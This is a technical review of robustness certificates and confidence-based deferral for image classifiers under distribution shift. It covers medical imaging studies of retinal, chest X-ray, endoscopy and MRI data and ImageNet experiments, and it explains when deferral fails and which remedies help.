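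At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, the proxy certified 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for ordinary smoothing. It needed 51 runs of the network per image, 50 of them to choose the label, instead of 2,000. At a radius of 0.5, it certified 29.0%, compared with 54.7%. Running the full certificate whenever the proxy fails to certify an image recovers the lost coverage, but takes 829 runs per image at the smaller radius.

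The original image must resemble the calibration images, but the attacked version need not. When a new scanner arrives, the 5% limit no longer applies until someone recalibrates the proxy. Recalibrating the proxy is easier than recalibrating a bound on selective risk because it requires no labels. A clinic could take 500 recent images and run the computationally intensive certificate on each, about a million runs in total. That would restore the guarantee that the classifier's labels are stable, but it would not show whether the classifier had begun to mislabel the new scanner's images.

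### Does CalCErt certify confidence?

A certificate for the label does not protect the confidence score that a clinic compares with its deferral threshold. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to bound how misleading that score can become after a small change to the images. They sort calibration images into bins by confidence and, for every change of size up to R, claim that

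|accuracy − average confidence| ≤ C + √(ln(2/α)/(2m)) + L·R.

C is the gap between average confidence and accuracy, measured on the unaltered images in the bin, m is the number of those images, and α is the permitted chance of error. L is meant to limit how fast confidence can change. Suppose a bin holds 200 images with an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.80, so C is 0.05. With α = 0.05, the middle term is about 0.10. If L is 0.5 and R is 0.1, the last term is 0.05, and the total is about 0.20.

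The bound holds only if L is at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere within R of the images, but CalCErt uses only the slope at each image. The bound can therefore be badly wrong for confident predictions, where the softmax output is nearly flat. For example, a two-class network's confidence might depend on one measurement t as 1/(1 + e^(−100t)). At t = 0.1, the confidence is 0.99995 and the slope is about 0.0045, so by the formula, changing t by 0.1 can alter the confidence by at most 0.0005. Lowering t to 0 reduces the confidence to 0.5.

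The middle term has a separate problem because it allows only for chance differences between the calibration images and the population, while an attack can also lower accuracy by changing predicted labels. A true limit on the slope would solve this for bins that stay above 0.5, since a predicted label can change only where two classes tie, and neither can then exceed 0.5. With many classes, however, an image may have a confidence of 0.40 and a closest competitor at 0.39, so its label can change while its confidence hardly moves.

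CalCErt therefore gives an estimate, not a proof, and its reliability has to be tested. Fillioux and colleagues tested it on 11 sets of small medical images, with five kinds of perturbation of size 0.1 and four networks. They counted the share of bins in which the measured gap stayed below the bound. On the eight datasets whose test images resembled the calibration images, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins, compared with less than half for two simpler methods. It may have held so often largely because it was loose. For the two smaller of their three Vision Transformers, the bound was on average between 0.32 and 0.50 away from the measured gap, which can be at most 1.

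The other three datasets show abdominal organs, and their training and test images differ. On these datasets, the bound often held in 60% or more of bins for the Vision Transformers, and in 93% at best. For ResNet-18, an older design, it held in only 23% to 57%. Fillioux and colleagues warn that the bounds look tighter on these datasets only because the calibration images no longer match the test images. If a clinic sets its deferral threshold from such a bound, the bound could fail in most confidence bins after a shift.

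### Limits on the loss of accuracy

Some guarantees cover the shift itself. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much accuracy a classifier can lose when a whole population of images changes. It measures the shift by the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance the old images would have to move to become the new ones. Because this is an average, some images may move a long way and others not at all.

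The distance can refer to a transformation instead of pixel values. For a colour shift, Kumar and colleagues multiply the red, green and blue values by 2 raised to the powers θ_R, θ_G and θ_B, rescale the image, and measure the size of θ. The system applies one random colour shift to every image before classifying it. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of σ and the Wasserstein distance is at most ε, accuracy changes by at most

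2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

This works because the added noise makes the old and new images overlap. The formula gives the total variation distance between two Gaussians with centres ε apart. Without the noise, the total variation distance between images from two cameras is often close to its maximum of 1, which makes it useless as a measure of the shift.

Suppose σ is 0.8 and a new camera makes red 15% stronger in every picture. That is a θ_R of 0.2, so accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. The average distance is also 0.2 if 10% of the pictures shift by 2 and the rest do not change. Accuracy over the whole population can still fall by at most 10 points, but accuracy on the shifted pictures alone may fall by up to 79. If the shifted pictures all come from one clinic, the guarantee offers its patients little protection.

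The theorem covers any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the image and its label, so it also applies to deferral if the selector sees the same randomly shifted image. For example, a system might accept 80% of cases and be wrong on accepted cases that make up 2% of all cases, which gives a selective risk of 2.5%. After the same shift, accepted errors may rise to as much as 12% of all cases and coverage may fall to as low as 70%, so the guaranteed limit on selective risk is 12/70, or about 17%.

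These guarantees hold only if each image keeps its correct label and the shift follows the chosen transformation. A pure prevalence shift makes the distance infinite, because some healthy images would have to turn into diseased ones. Any change that the transformation can't produce also makes it infinite, such as blur when the certificate covers colour changes. The hospital also has to know ε, which is hard to estimate without photographs of the same patients from both cameras.

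A certificate can fail if the assumed radius, the largest shift it covers, is set too small. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) tested certificates for simplified causal models under shifts larger than the assumed radius. One that used the direction of the shift gave intervals about ten times narrower than those of a more general certificate, but only 30% of the true values fell inside them. The general certificate's intervals soon became too wide to be informative as the assumed radius grew.

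Training can also prepare a network for such shifts. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves a guarantee for networks trained to withstand both sampling error and attacks. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it applies as the training set grows without limit, so it gives no error rate for a particular hospital's data. The paper also warns that training against too large a shift can harm performance on ordinary images.

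### Certifying that an answer is correct

The reliability radius that Balcan and colleagues define guarantees that the label is correct as well as stable. The learner answers only where all the rules that fit the training data agree. In the earlier example, the intervals all agree from 3 to 6.

This guarantee needs no radius for a natural shift, because nobody has altered the measurements. For a patient at a new hospital, the label only has to be right for the measurement received. At 4.5, "diseased" is right however rare such patients were in the training data. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee correct labels on a larger region under the same assumptions.

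A shift changes how many patients fall in the region where the possible intervals disagree. Suppose this region covers values between 1 and 3 and between 6 and 9, and contains 5% of the old hospital's patients but 40% of the new hospital's. Deferrals rise from 5% to 40%, but the accepted answers remain correct. Balcan and colleagues give an upper limit on this rise for some simple cases, such as classifiers with one flat boundary when both populations follow log-concave distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian.

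As before, the true labelling rule must belong to a known family, and it must be the same at both hospitals. For images, the family would have to be very large, perhaps all networks of a certain design. For almost any new image, there would probably be two networks in the family that fit all the training data but label the image differently, so the learner would defer nearly everything. Balcan and colleagues extend the theory to cases where no rule fits the data perfectly, but flexible families remain a problem.

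### Features that should not change

Qiao and colleagues try to keep labels correct and radii large by basing the classifier on *causal factors*. Their method, GLEAN, assumes that an image contains such factors, for example the shape of a digit, and that their relation to the label is the same in every setting. The relation between the label and other features, such as the digit's colour, may reverse from one setting to another.

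GLEAN looks for the causal factors by training on data from several sources. Its training loss includes a penalty for each source that grows if rescaling the classifier's output would lower the loss there. If one classifier suits every source equally well, no such rescaling helps. A classifier based on colour would be penalised if colour predicted the label well in one source and poorly in another, but not if colour had the same relation to the label in all of them. For example, if two hospitals both put a marker on scans of severe cases, GLEAN would not penalise a classifier for relying on the marker.

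The certificate comes from smoothing the encoder's features, so it would hold equally well if the encoder had learned colour instead of shape. The causal assumption affects whether the certified label is right and whether the radius stays large at a new site, but the certificate proves neither. Even an encoder that had learned the true causes would fail under annotation shift. If two centres grade the same lesion differently, the relation between cause and label differs between them, and the classifier can give a wrong grade with a large certified radius at one of them.

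## Does deferral catch the errors on shifted medical images?

A hospital that installs a selective classifier may keep the confidence threshold its developer chose. Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026) tested a threshold reused this way in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*. They trained three networks on fundus photographs from two eye hospitals in Faridpur, Bangladesh, to recognize eight diseases and healthy eyes. The system averages the networks' class probabilities and uses the highest average as its confidence score. They set the threshold on Faridpur photographs, aiming for 95% accuracy among the accepted answers, then applied it unchanged to two public collections from elsewhere, JSIEC and RFMiD.

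The table converts their results into cases per 1,000 photographs.

| Photographs | Errors without deferral | Deferred | Errors among the deferred | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faridpur | 91 | 120 | 44 | 47 | 5.3% |
| JSIEC | 227 | 330 | 127 | 100 | 15.0% |
| RFMiD | 425 | 410 | 227 | 198 | 33.5% |

Deferral caught about half of the errors in each collection, but to do so it deferred 12% of the photographs in Faridpur and 41% on RFMiD. Random deferral at the same rates would have caught 12% and 41% of the errors, so the score was about four times as good as chance in Faridpur and only 1.3 times as good on RFMiD. The classifier was less confident on the new images, and staff would have seen from the rise in deferrals that something had changed, but a third of the answers it accepted on RFMiD were still wrong.

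A hospital could see worse results than these. Both outside collections contain diseases for which the classifier has no label, but Sourav and colleagues tested it only on the seven classes that each collection shares with Faridpur. The classifier could still choose any of its nine labels, and a label outside the shared seven counted as an error. For example, glaucoma is not a shared class on RFMiD, so every "glaucoma" answer there was wrong. A clinic would also see patients with the excluded diseases, which would add to the accepted errors.

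### Would a new threshold have helped?

With labelled photographs from the new site, a clinic could raise the threshold until the accepted answers were accurate enough. At a target of 90% accuracy, the classifier could answer every photograph in Faridpur, but only the most confident 52% on JSIEC and the most confident 14% on RFMiD. The other 86% of the RFMiD photographs would have to go to a human.

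The confidence ranking itself got worse. On the Faridpur images, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one 87% of the time. This fell to 75% on JSIEC and 68% on RFMiD, where chance would be 50%.

Many of the errors were healthy eyes that the classifier labelled as glaucoma. When it had to choose between glaucoma, healthy and myopia, it called 56% of the healthy RFMiD eyes glaucoma, averaged over three training runs. On REFUGE, a separate collection of 800 photographs for glaucoma research, it recognized 97.5% of the eyes with glaucoma but only 24% of the normal ones. The boundary between the two classes was unclear even in the original Faridpur data, where Sourav and colleagues found 167 groups of identical photographs filed under both "glaucoma" and "healthy" and removed them before training.

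They also tried to correct for prevalence shift, using unlabelled photographs from the new collections. On JSIEC, the correction improved the ranking for all eight systems. On RFMiD, it made the ranking worse for six of the eight when the systems could choose only among the shared classes. If only prevalence had changed, the correction should have helped on both collections, so the appearance of the images or the labelling probably changed too.

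Better features helped more. Sourav and colleagues added a network that processes only the optic disc, where glaucoma shows, and averaged its predictions with those of the other networks. The share of photographs that the system could classify with 90% accuracy rose from 14% to 31% on RFMiD and from 52% to 62% on JSIEC. The gain on RFMiD may be overstated, because earlier results on both collections had influenced the design and these figures come from the most favourable of three training runs on RFMiD. Pretraining on retinal photographs did not bring a similar gain. After fine-tuning, RETFound, the network that Mardhani used, labelled 48% of the RFMiD photographs correctly, compared with 57.5% for the three ordinary networks.

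### When the most confident answers are wrong

Researchers had already seen deferral fail on retinal photographs in 2021, when Band and colleagues published the Retina Benchmark. It tests uncertainty scores for diabetic retinopathy under two kinds of shift. In one, models train on photographs showing at most moderate disease and are tested on photographs showing severe disease. In the other, they train on photographs from the United States and are tested on photographs from India, where the cameras, patients and image quality differ. The benchmark's Bayesian methods, such as Monte Carlo dropout, improved deferral on familiar images but were less reliable on the photographs from India.

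In *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023) investigated why deferral can fail on such images. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased eye gets a higher disease probability than a randomly chosen healthy one. On the Indian photographs, AUROC fell when the model deferred the most uncertain ones, although it should have risen. It was 0.94 without deferral, 0.91 after the model deferred half of the photographs, and 0.82 after it deferred 70%.

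Deferral worked as intended on American photographs, raising AUROC from 0.87 without deferral to an average of 0.91 over the range of deferral rates. Without deferral, the model scored higher in India than in the United States, so a hospital that tested it only that way would have had no reason to expect problems.

False positives caused the trouble. With two classes, the entropy score depends only on the logit's distance from zero. Most of the diseased eyes that the model missed had logits near zero, so it deferred them early. But some healthy Indian eyes had logits far from zero on the diseased side, and the model was more confident about these wrong answers than about any healthy eye it had labelled correctly. As the threshold rose, the model deferred the correctly labelled healthy eyes and kept the false positives.

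Srivastava and colleagues show how this can happen with two artificial measurements. The first, x₁, separates class A from class B, with averages of 0 and 5. The second, x₂, averages 0 at the training site and 5 at the new site, and its average is the same for both classes. Each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.4. Because the two share some noise, a classifier can reduce that noise by subtracting part of x₂ from x₁. The best logit for the training site works out as

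logit = 5.95·x₁ − 2.38·x₂ − 14.9,

where a positive value means class B. At the training site, the average logit is −14.9 for class A and 14.9 for class B, and about 0.3% of each class gets the wrong label. At the new site x₂ is 5 higher, so every logit falls by 11.9. Class A now averages −26.8, and the classifier is extremely confident about it. Class B averages 3.0, and about 29% of it gets the wrong label. The first measurement still separates the classes as well as before, but the classifier had learned to use the second one in a way that only suited the training site. On the retinal photographs, the healthy eyes were the ones that crossed the boundary.

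### A falling AUROC with fewer errors

AUROC can fall after deferral even when selective risk improves. In an invented example with 1,000 eyes, the model labels every diseased eye correctly, and the false positives have the same range of scores as the diseased eyes.

| | Diseased | Healthy, labelled healthy | Healthy, labelled diseased | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 450 | 490 | 60 | 94.0% | 0.95 |
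| 70% deferred | 270 | 20 | 10 | 96.7% | 0.83 |

Deferral removes 50 of the 60 errors, and accuracy on the accepted cases rises. But AUROC compares diseased eyes with healthy ones, and a third of the remaining healthy eyes are false positives, up from a ninth before deferral. A healthy person whose photograph the model keeps is therefore more likely to get a false alarm.

Srivastava and colleagues' first model was 86% accurate on the Indian photographs without deferral, and its accuracy averaged 90% across deferral rates. Deferral reduced errors overall, but at some thresholds, deferring more photographs made the accepted answers less accurate.

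### Better uncertainty estimates were not enough

Monte Carlo dropout did not solve the problem. The model using it had an AUROC of 0.96 on the Indian photographs when it deferred no cases, but its AUROC dropped steeply once it deferred more than 10% of them. The networks that dropout produces may all have relied on the same misleading feature.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried contrastive pretraining, which teaches a network to give similar features to two altered copies of one image and different features to different images. They used unlabelled photographs from both countries, hoping the network would learn features that worked in both. Instead, the pretraining made the two countries' images easier to tell apart. A simple classifier given only two summary features identified the country for 63% of the images before pretraining and 74% after it. The pretraining uses no information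 about disease, so the network can learn differences in contrast or resolution just as easily as signs of disease.

The experiments were repeated on chest X-rays, with training on one large collection, CheXpert, and testing on another, ChestX-ray14. The model predicted whether each of five conditions was present. The shift combined several types. Each condition was present in about half of the training images but only 2% to 12% of the test images. Software also extracted the labels from written radiology reports, using different methods for the two collections, so some of the apparent errors may be labelling mistakes. For consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion, performance fell as the model deferred more cases, over part of the range of deferral rates.

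The table gives AUROC for several versions of a Vision Transformer, a newer network design. "Average" is the average over all deferral rates from 0 to 95%.

| Method | Retina, no deferral | Retina, average | Chest, no deferral | Chest, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Contrastive pretraining | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
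| Split referral | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Adversarial training | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Without deferral, the methods perform almost identically. Their averages differ by at most 0.15 on the retinal photographs, so comparing them this way would not have helped a hospital choose between them.

### Two remedies that worked

Split referral changes only which cases the model defers. It ranks the "healthy" and "diseased" answers separately, then defers the same share of each group. The idea comes from a workshop paper of the same year, *Avoiding Catastrophic Referral Failures In Medical Images Under Domain Shift*.

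Suppose a model gives 600 "healthy" answers, of which 95% are right, and 400 "diseased" answers, of which 80% are right. Its overall accuracy is 89%. The model is more confident about the "diseased" answers, so if it defers the least confident half of all cases, it defers 500 "healthy" answers. The 100 that remain are 99% right, but the 400 "diseased" answers are still only 80% right, so accuracy falls to 84%. With split referral, the model defers the least confident half of each group instead, keeping 300 "healthy" answers and 200 "diseased" ones. If these are 97% and 86% right, accuracy rises to 93%.

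Srivastava and colleagues prove that accuracy always rises with split referral if, among the new images, those with a higher predicted probability of disease are diseased more often, even if the probabilities themselves are badly wrong. Under this condition, the most confident positive answers and the most confident negative answers are also the most accurate of their kind. Since the method keeps the two kinds in fixed proportions, referring the least confident of each raises overall accuracy. The final accuracy still depends on the starting accuracy, so a clinic needs labelled cases to find out whether the result is good enough.

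Split referral uses two thresholds, one for each answer. The clinic can set them from a batch of recent unlabelled images. If the images change again, it has to set new thresholds to keep the shares equal.

Adversarial training goes further and changes the model's features. While the model learns the diagnosis from labelled American photographs, a second network learns to classify images as American or Indian from the model's features. Training rewards the model for features that make this classification impossible. In the artificial example, the model would learn to ignore x₂. This method had the best results on the retinal photographs, where it lowered the calibration error from 0.104 to 0.039. But it requires retraining with unlabelled images from the new site, and it made the model somewhat worse on American photographs, where the average AUROC across deferral rates fell from 0.93 to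 0.90.

Importance weighting, which gives more weight to training images that resemble the new ones, was less dependable. It did not help with the usual training settings. When Srivastava and colleagues trained more slowly, the weighting improved deferral on the Indian photographs but clearly worsened it on the American ones. They suggest that a few unusual American images get most of the weight, a problem that also affects reweighted calibration sets.

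### Endoscopy

More recent work on endoscopy seems more encouraging. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to distinguish abnormal from normal images of the digestive tract. They used 837 images of one resolution for training and validation, and tested the networks on 5,909 images of other resolutions. They used the entropy of the averaged probabilities as the confidence score.

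Deferral raised accuracy from 68.3% at full coverage to 85.2% when the system kept only the most confident quarter of the images. But nearly all the remaining errors were missed abnormalities, which are more dangerous than false alarms. The system recognized 98.5% of the normal images it kept but only 61.1% of the abnormal ones.

These rates, together with the overall accuracy, imply the following counts per 1,000 images.

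| Answer | Accepted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Normal" | 193 | 35 |
| "Abnormal" | 57 | 2 |

In the study by Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues, about 18% of the accepted "normal" answers were wrong, compared with about 4% of the accepted "abnormal" ones. This seems to contradict their interpretation that deferral reliably identifies confident normal cases. A clinic could reasonably act on the "abnormal" answers but would still have to check the "normal" ones.

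The experiment also exaggerates the effect of resolution. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues got an accuracy of 96.6% when they split the same collection at random, but that split leaves several times as many images for training. Resolution may also vary with the type of endoscope or the part of the body, as they acknowledge. The drop from 96.6% to 68.3% therefore combines several causes.

Recalibration on labelled images from the new resolutions lowered the calibration error from 0.172 to 0.036 but left AUROC at 0.72. The average accuracy over all coverages was 0.786 with the ensemble's entropy and 0.779 with a single network's confidence, which suggests that the choice of score had little to do with the improvement.

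A second test on the larynx used 73 patients whose images came from other resolution groups. The system combined many video frames into one answer per patient. Its answers were all correct for the most confident quarter of patients, but that is only about 18 people. By the binomial formula used earlier, 18 correct answers out of 18 are compatible with a true error rate of up to 15%.

### Deferral can fail without any shift

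Deferral can lower AUROC even without a distribution shift. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) predicted 25 conditions, such as kidney failure, in intensive care patients from chest X-rays and measurements in their electronic records. The training and test patients came from the same source. The main model, which combines both kinds of data, had an AUROC of 0.739 without deferral and an average of 0.705 across deferral rates. Two other models that combine the two also did worse with deferral.

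Lechuga López and colleagues blame poor calibration among patients who have the condition. Calibration looks excellent overall, with an average error of about 2 percentage points for the main model, but the error is 49 points among patients who have the condition and 9 points among those who do not.

A perfectly calibrated model can have the same pattern, so this comparison is less alarming than it seems. Suppose 8% of patients have a condition and a model gives every patient an 8% probability of having it. Its overall calibration error is zero. For patients with the condition, the model gives "absent" a probability of 92% and is always wrong, so the error is 92 points. For the others, the error is 8 points. For one of the 25 conditions, the model that used only electronic records had errors of 0.6 points overall, 92 points for patients with the condition and 7 points for those without. These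 figures may mostly reflect that the condition is rare and hard to predict.

The rarity of a condition can also explain the drop in AUROC. Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and the model answers "absent" for all 1,000. It then defers the 500 least certain cases, which include 70 of the patients with the condition. The error rate falls from 8% among all patients to 2% among the remaining 500. AUROC now depends on how well the model's scores separate the ten remaining patients with the condition from the 490 without it. The model gave all 500 a very low probability of having the condition, so its ranking of them may be little better than chance.

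This would be a success for a clinic that only wants fewer errors, but nobody will review those ten patients, and the model is very confident that they are well. Lechuga López and colleagues are therefore right to worry about rare conditions, even if calibration is not the best explanation. Giving rare conditions more weight during training raised the average AUROC across deferral rates to 0.764, though the gains varied widely between conditions and were rarely statistically significant.

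### Asking a model how confident it is

Vision-language models give text answers to questions about images. A user can also ask such a model to state its confidence as a number, which requires no access to its class probabilities. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested whether this number could be used to choose which brain scans to defer. They asked eight openly available models whether a single MRI slice showed a tumour or another gross abnormality. The slices came from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and from 100 healthy volunteers.

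For the glioma patients, the threshold was chosen by trying every possible value and checking the results against the correct answers, which should favour the models. Even so, none of the eight models reached a selective risk of 5% or less at any threshold. With selective risk limited to 10%, Gemma-4-12B could answer 24.4% of the slices, and none of the others could answer more than 2.5%.

Even the best model averaged only 66% accuracy over the two classes, where guessing would give 50%. The models' stated confidence did not reflect their low accuracy. For MedGemma-4B, which has extra medical training, stated confidence averaged 95%, although the model missed more than half of the slices with a lesion. Larger lesions were easier to find, but the models' confidence hardly changed with lesion size.

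Gemma-4-12B's confidence depended mostly on which answer it gave. Its confidence averaged 0.97 for "tumour" answers and about 0.905 for "no tumour" answers, whether they were right or wrong. A threshold between these values would mainly select the "tumour" answers. The table shows how often each answer was right, calculated from the model's error rates.

| Slices from | "Tumour" answers that are right | "No tumour" answers that are right |
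|---|---|---|
| Glioma patients | 83% | 44% |
| Healthy volunteers | 0% | 100% |

Among the glioma patients, the more confident answer is also right more often, so the confidence score seems to contain useful information. Among the healthy volunteers, it is always wrong. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues express this with a formula for the covariance between confidence c and correctness z, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A positive covariance means that right answers tend to get higher confidence. One part of it is

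q(1 − q) · (μ₁ − μ₀) · (PPV − NPV).

Here q is the share of "tumour" answers, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average confidences for "tumour" and "no tumour" answers. PPV is the share of "tumour" answers that are right, and NPV is the same for "no tumour". The rest of the covariance comes from differences in confidence between right and wrong answers of the same kind, which are close to zero for this model. With the figures above, the formula gives about +0.006 for the patients and −0.016 for the volunteers. The sign changes because PPV − NPV changes sign, even if the model's confidences are the same for both groups.

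This is an extreme prevalence shift, from abnormalities in 70% of slices to none. The images also differ because software had removed the skull from the patients' scans but not from the volunteers'. InternVL2.5-8B was right on 96% of the healthy slices, so a hospital that tested it only on those would conclude that it met a 5% error limit without deferring anything, even though it found only 42% of the lesions among the patients.

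### Segmentation: pixels or whole images?

A segmentation model labels every pixel, for example to outline a tumour, so it can defer single pixels or whole images. This choice affects which errors deferral can catch. Suppose a scan of 240 by 240 pixels contains a lesion of 100 pixels, and the model confidently labels all of them as healthy tissue, so that only 0.17% of the scan's pixels are wrong. If the model defers its most uncertain 5% of pixels, it will probably defer the blurred edges of other structures and not the missed lesion.

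Doctors also can't do much with scattered single pixels, so a clinic will usually want to defer whole images, which requires one uncertainty score per image. The average over all pixels mostly reflects the background, and the maximum can trigger a deferral because of one uncertain pixel at an edge. Neither score responds to a lesion that the model has missed with high confidence.

Segmentation errors can also affect a later diagnosis. Sourav and colleagues' disc network depends on an earlier step that finds and outlines the optic disc. The learned method located the disc in 92.7% of the Faridpur photographs. For the rest, the system used a simple brightness rule and continued to a diagnosis, although it could have deferred them. The outlines were very accurate on 15 test images from another collection, but Sourav and colleagues note that this does not guarantee their quality elsewhere.

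### Why the results differ

The table lists the classification experiments by type of shift, score and measure.

| Study | Change in the data | Score | Measure | Effect of deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourav and colleagues, RFMiD | New site, other mix of diseases | Highest probability, ensemble | Accuracy | 57.5% → 66.5% at 0.59 coverage |
| Srivastava and colleagues, retina | New country and cameras | Entropy | AUROC | 0.94 → 0.82 at 0.30 coverage |
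| Srivastava and colleagues, chest | New collection, rarer diseases, other labelling | Entropy | AUROC | 0.82 → 0.84 on average |
| Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues | New resolutions, small training set | Entropy, ensemble | Accuracy | 68.3% → 85.2% at 0.25 coverage |
| Lechuga López and colleagues | None | Entropy | AUROC | 0.74 → 0.71 on average |
| Sabbaghziarani and colleagues | Patients compared with healthy volunteers | Stated confidence | Coverage at 5% risk | Zero for all models on patients |

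The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement. Accuracy improved in both studies that relied on it, and on average in Srivastava and colleagues' retinal experiment, where AUROC fell. Deferral under shift would look fairly successful if all the studies had reported only accuracy, but much worse if they had all reported AUROC.

The formula for the score explains little of the difference between the retinal and endoscopy results, since both experiments used entropy. Stated confidence is an exception, because a model can output almost the same number for every answer of one kind.

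The direction of the errors matters more. The shift made the retinal models predict "diseased" too often and the endoscopy model predict "normal" too often. In both cases, only one of the two answers stayed fairly reliable, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Split referral works because it treats the two answers separately. A hospital testing a system can do the same by calculating the error rate for each kind of accepted answer.

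Accuracy at full coverage also gives little warning that deferral will fail. AUROC collapsed on the Indian retinal photographs even though the model labelled 86% of them correctly, while in endoscopy deferral raised accuracy a great deal from a starting point of 68%. Reviewing the deferred cases does not reveal the problem either, because the confident errors are not deferred.

A hospital therefore needs to check a random sample of the accepted answers. On RFMiD, where the selective risk was 33.5%, a specialist who checked 20 answers would find about seven errors, instead of the one expected at a risk of 5%. On JSIEC, where the risk was about 15%, a sample of 20 would contain about three errors, which could easily be bad luck. The specialist would need to check about 100 photographs to distinguish a risk of 15% from one of 5% with reasonable confidence.

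## Does deferral catch the errors in other kinds of perception?

The medical experiments changed several things at once, such as the camera, the patients and the grading, so it is hard to tell which change made deferral fail. Researchers working with everyday photographs can add one kind of shift at a time. Liang and colleagues did this with EVA, a large pretrained network that labels 88.8% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. They kept the network fixed and compared different confidence scores. They started with the 50,000 ordinary test photographs and added copies with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, as well as 17,256 photographs of things outside ImageNet's thousand classes.

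The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve, first over all coverages and then over coverages up to 0.10. Each area is divided by the width of its coverage range, so it is an average selective risk.

| Test photographs | Logit margin, all coverages | Highest probability, all coverages | Logit margin, up to 0.10 | Highest probability, up to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.4% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 3.2% |
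| Ordinary and corrupted | 4.8% | 5.9% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary and unseen classes | 11.7% | 12.6% | 1.0% | 13.1% |
| All three | 5.4% | 6.6% | 0.3% | 5.2% |

The last row looks mild because unseen classes make up only 1.7% of that mixture, compared with 26% of the one above it.

### Why risk can rise again at low coverage

With unseen classes mixed in, EVA's error rate at full coverage was about 34%. For most confidence scores, selective risk fell as the threshold rose, then climbed back almost to 34% as coverage approached zero. Only the logit margin, the geometric margin and a score based on nearest neighbours avoided this rise.

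At a coverage of 0.01, the classifier answers about 670 of the 67,256 photographs. If 200 of these show unseen classes, selective risk is at least about 30%. At a coverage of 0.50, the same 200 photographs add only 0.6 percentage points to selective risk. The low-coverage end of the curve therefore depends on the few photographs with the highest scores, and raising the threshold removes them last.

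The softmax can give such images high scores because it divides by a sum over all thousand classes. Suppose EVA labels a lizard correctly, with the second-highest logit 5 below the top and the other 998 logits 7 below. Those 998 classes each get little probability but together get nearly half, so the highest probability is only 0.52. Suppose also that on a photograph of an unseen object, the second-highest logit is 2 below the top and the rest are 12 below, which gives a highest probability of 0.88. Deferring by softmax score would send the lizard to review first, whereas deferring by margin would send the unseen object first, because its margin is 2 and the lizard's is 5. Liang and colleagues expect that for unseen objects no logit will be clearly higher than the others, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

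The nearest-neighbour score measures how far an image is from known ones. It did slightly better than the margin with unseen classes, averaging 10.8%, but much worse on ordinary photographs, at 4.6%.

The margin's advantage disappeared on iWildCam, a set of pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. Liang and colleagues tested another network on 8,154 pictures from the camera sites used in training and 42,791 from new sites. Averaged over all coverages, selective risk was 10.0% with the margin and 10.1% with the highest probability. Up to a coverage of 0.10, the margin was slightly worse, at 1.8% against 1.4%. Adding the new sites hardly changed the averages, but this does not show that a new location is harmless, because the mix of species may also differ between sites.

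All these curves use the correct labels of the test images, including the shifted ones. A low curve shows that a good threshold exists, but not how to find it. Liang and colleagues left open how to build a calibration set and choose a threshold. The threshold that Sourav and colleagues carried over from Faridpur let through many errors elsewhere.

### Repairing the score of an existing classifier

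EfficientNet-V2-XL, like EVA, is an accurate network whose highest probability ranks errors badly. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) compared scores on 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, including this one. No threshold on EfficientNet-V2-XL's highest probability brought selective risk below 5%, but a different score computed from the same logits brought it to 2% at a coverage of 0.55.

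Their score subtracts the average logit z̄ from every logit, divides by the size of the result, and takes the highest value:

s(x) = max (z_i − z̄) / ‖z − z̄‖_p, where ‖v‖_p = (Σ|v_i|^p)^(1/p).

Suppose p is 4, the top logit is 6 above the average, the second-highest is 5 above it, and the others are close to it. The score is 6/(6⁴ + 5⁴)^(1/4), or about 0.91. If the second-highest is only 1 above the average, the score is almost 1. Doubling every logit changes neither score, so an image can't get a high score just because all its logits are large. A large p also makes the many small logits have little effect on the score. Cattelan and Silva chose p by trying several values on labelled photographs, and fewer than 500 photographs were enough for ImageNet.

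To compare networks of different accuracy, Cattelan and Silva rescaled the area under the risk–coverage curve so that 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 a random one. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the new score lowered the rescaled area from 0.44 to 0.17. The plain logit margin, which needs no tuning, reached 0.19. For VGG16, an older and less accurate network, the highest probability was best at 0.184, while the margin and the new score both scored about 0.20. Of the 84 networks, 58 improved clearly. For the other 26, Cattelan and Silva kept the highest probability as the confidence score.

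After this repair, the more accurate of two networks almost always had the lower risk–coverage curve. Poor scores came mostly from networks that spread their probabilities too widely, not from overconfident ones. Cattelan and Silva suspect the cause is training on softened labels, as in label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1. Ordinary temperature scaling, tuned for calibration, brought only small gains.

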